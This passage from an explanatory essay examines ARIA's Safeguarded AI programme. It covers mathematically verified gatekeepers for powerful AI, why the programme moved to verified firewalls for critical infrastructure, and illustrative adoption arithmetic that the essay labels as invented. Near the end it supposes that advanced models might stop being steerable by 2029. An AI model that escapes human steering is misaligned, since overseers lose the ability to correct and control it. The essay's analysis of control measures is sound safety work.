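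Ammann suggests proving, for example, that a computing cluster used no more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model. But the proof would not show that the owner has no other clusters, and rivals would still have to confirm that it describes the cluster actually in use. Both checks would depend on inspectors, sales records or secure hardware, so some trust would remain necessary. Still, checking for undeclared clusters may be easier than judging whether a rival's AI is safe.

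### How ARIA's programme changed course

The UK agency ARIA has tested parts of the argument in practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. According to Ammann, who later succeeded him as director, the programme's original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers.

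The original plan reserved £18 million for machine-learning research on AI systems that could use the programme's mathematical tools. In 2025 ARIA cancelled this research shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded expectations. He now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help, and thought he would probably have funded none of the applicants. The £18 million went to expanding the tools instead.

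That decision supports the premise that the price of guarantees can fall in time. Dalrymple wanted AI that was good at formal mathematics and concluded that ordinary commercial progress would supply much of it. He also hoped AI companies would train their models on the programme's open-source tools, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests.

The hoped-for consensus did not develop in the same way. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had also dropped a second round of projects that would have applied guaranteed AI to physical systems. The projects were meant to show a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. On the programme's website, Ammann's team explained that the programme had originally hypothesised that developers might not make high-risk AI with both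 civilian and harmful uses openly available, and that rapid progress had falsified this.

Between 2024 and 2026, proofs became much cheaper while an agreement to rely on gatekeepers became less likely. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that price alone decides adoption, at least among AI developers. The price fell for proofs about software, but no developer could buy a gatekeeper with a sound world model for general use at any price. A programme of a few years might also be too short to change international opinion.

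ARIA now concentrates on cybersecurity. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet. In 2026 ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

This changes who has to adopt the guarantees. A gatekeeper for powerful AI protects the world only from the systems of developers who install it, and the last few holdouts may account for much of the risk. A firewall protects the company that buys it, even from an AI whose developer rejected every safeguard, so companies have a selfish reason to pay for one and no treaty is necessary. A lower price could therefore make a large difference to adoption.

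These guarantees cover less, since a firewall can't prevent manipulation or stop an employee from giving away a password. They can still remove more risk if more people adopt them. Suppose gatekeepers on all powerful AI would cover 60% of the risk, but only 2% of developers would accept them. By the simple formula, they would remove 1.2% of the risk, if their assumptions held. Verified infrastructure that covered only 10% of the risk would remove 5% if half of its operators adopted it. These numbers are also invented, but they show how ARIA could have had more effect with a less ambitious goal.

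Ammann hopes that the demonstrations will also change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe is possible, and that others will use the tools after the programme ends in late 2027. This could revive interest in gatekeepers, but it would take time, and the argument for urgency is based on the assumption that there may be little time left.

The programme also depends on alignment more than its original purpose might suggest. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, although the programme does not require anyone to trust AI blindly. One of her open questions is whether the programme should assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they stopped being steerable in 2029, a verified firewall already in use would keep working, provided that its specification was right and nobody had tampered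 with the hardware. But engineers would lose much of the help they need to specify and build the next one.
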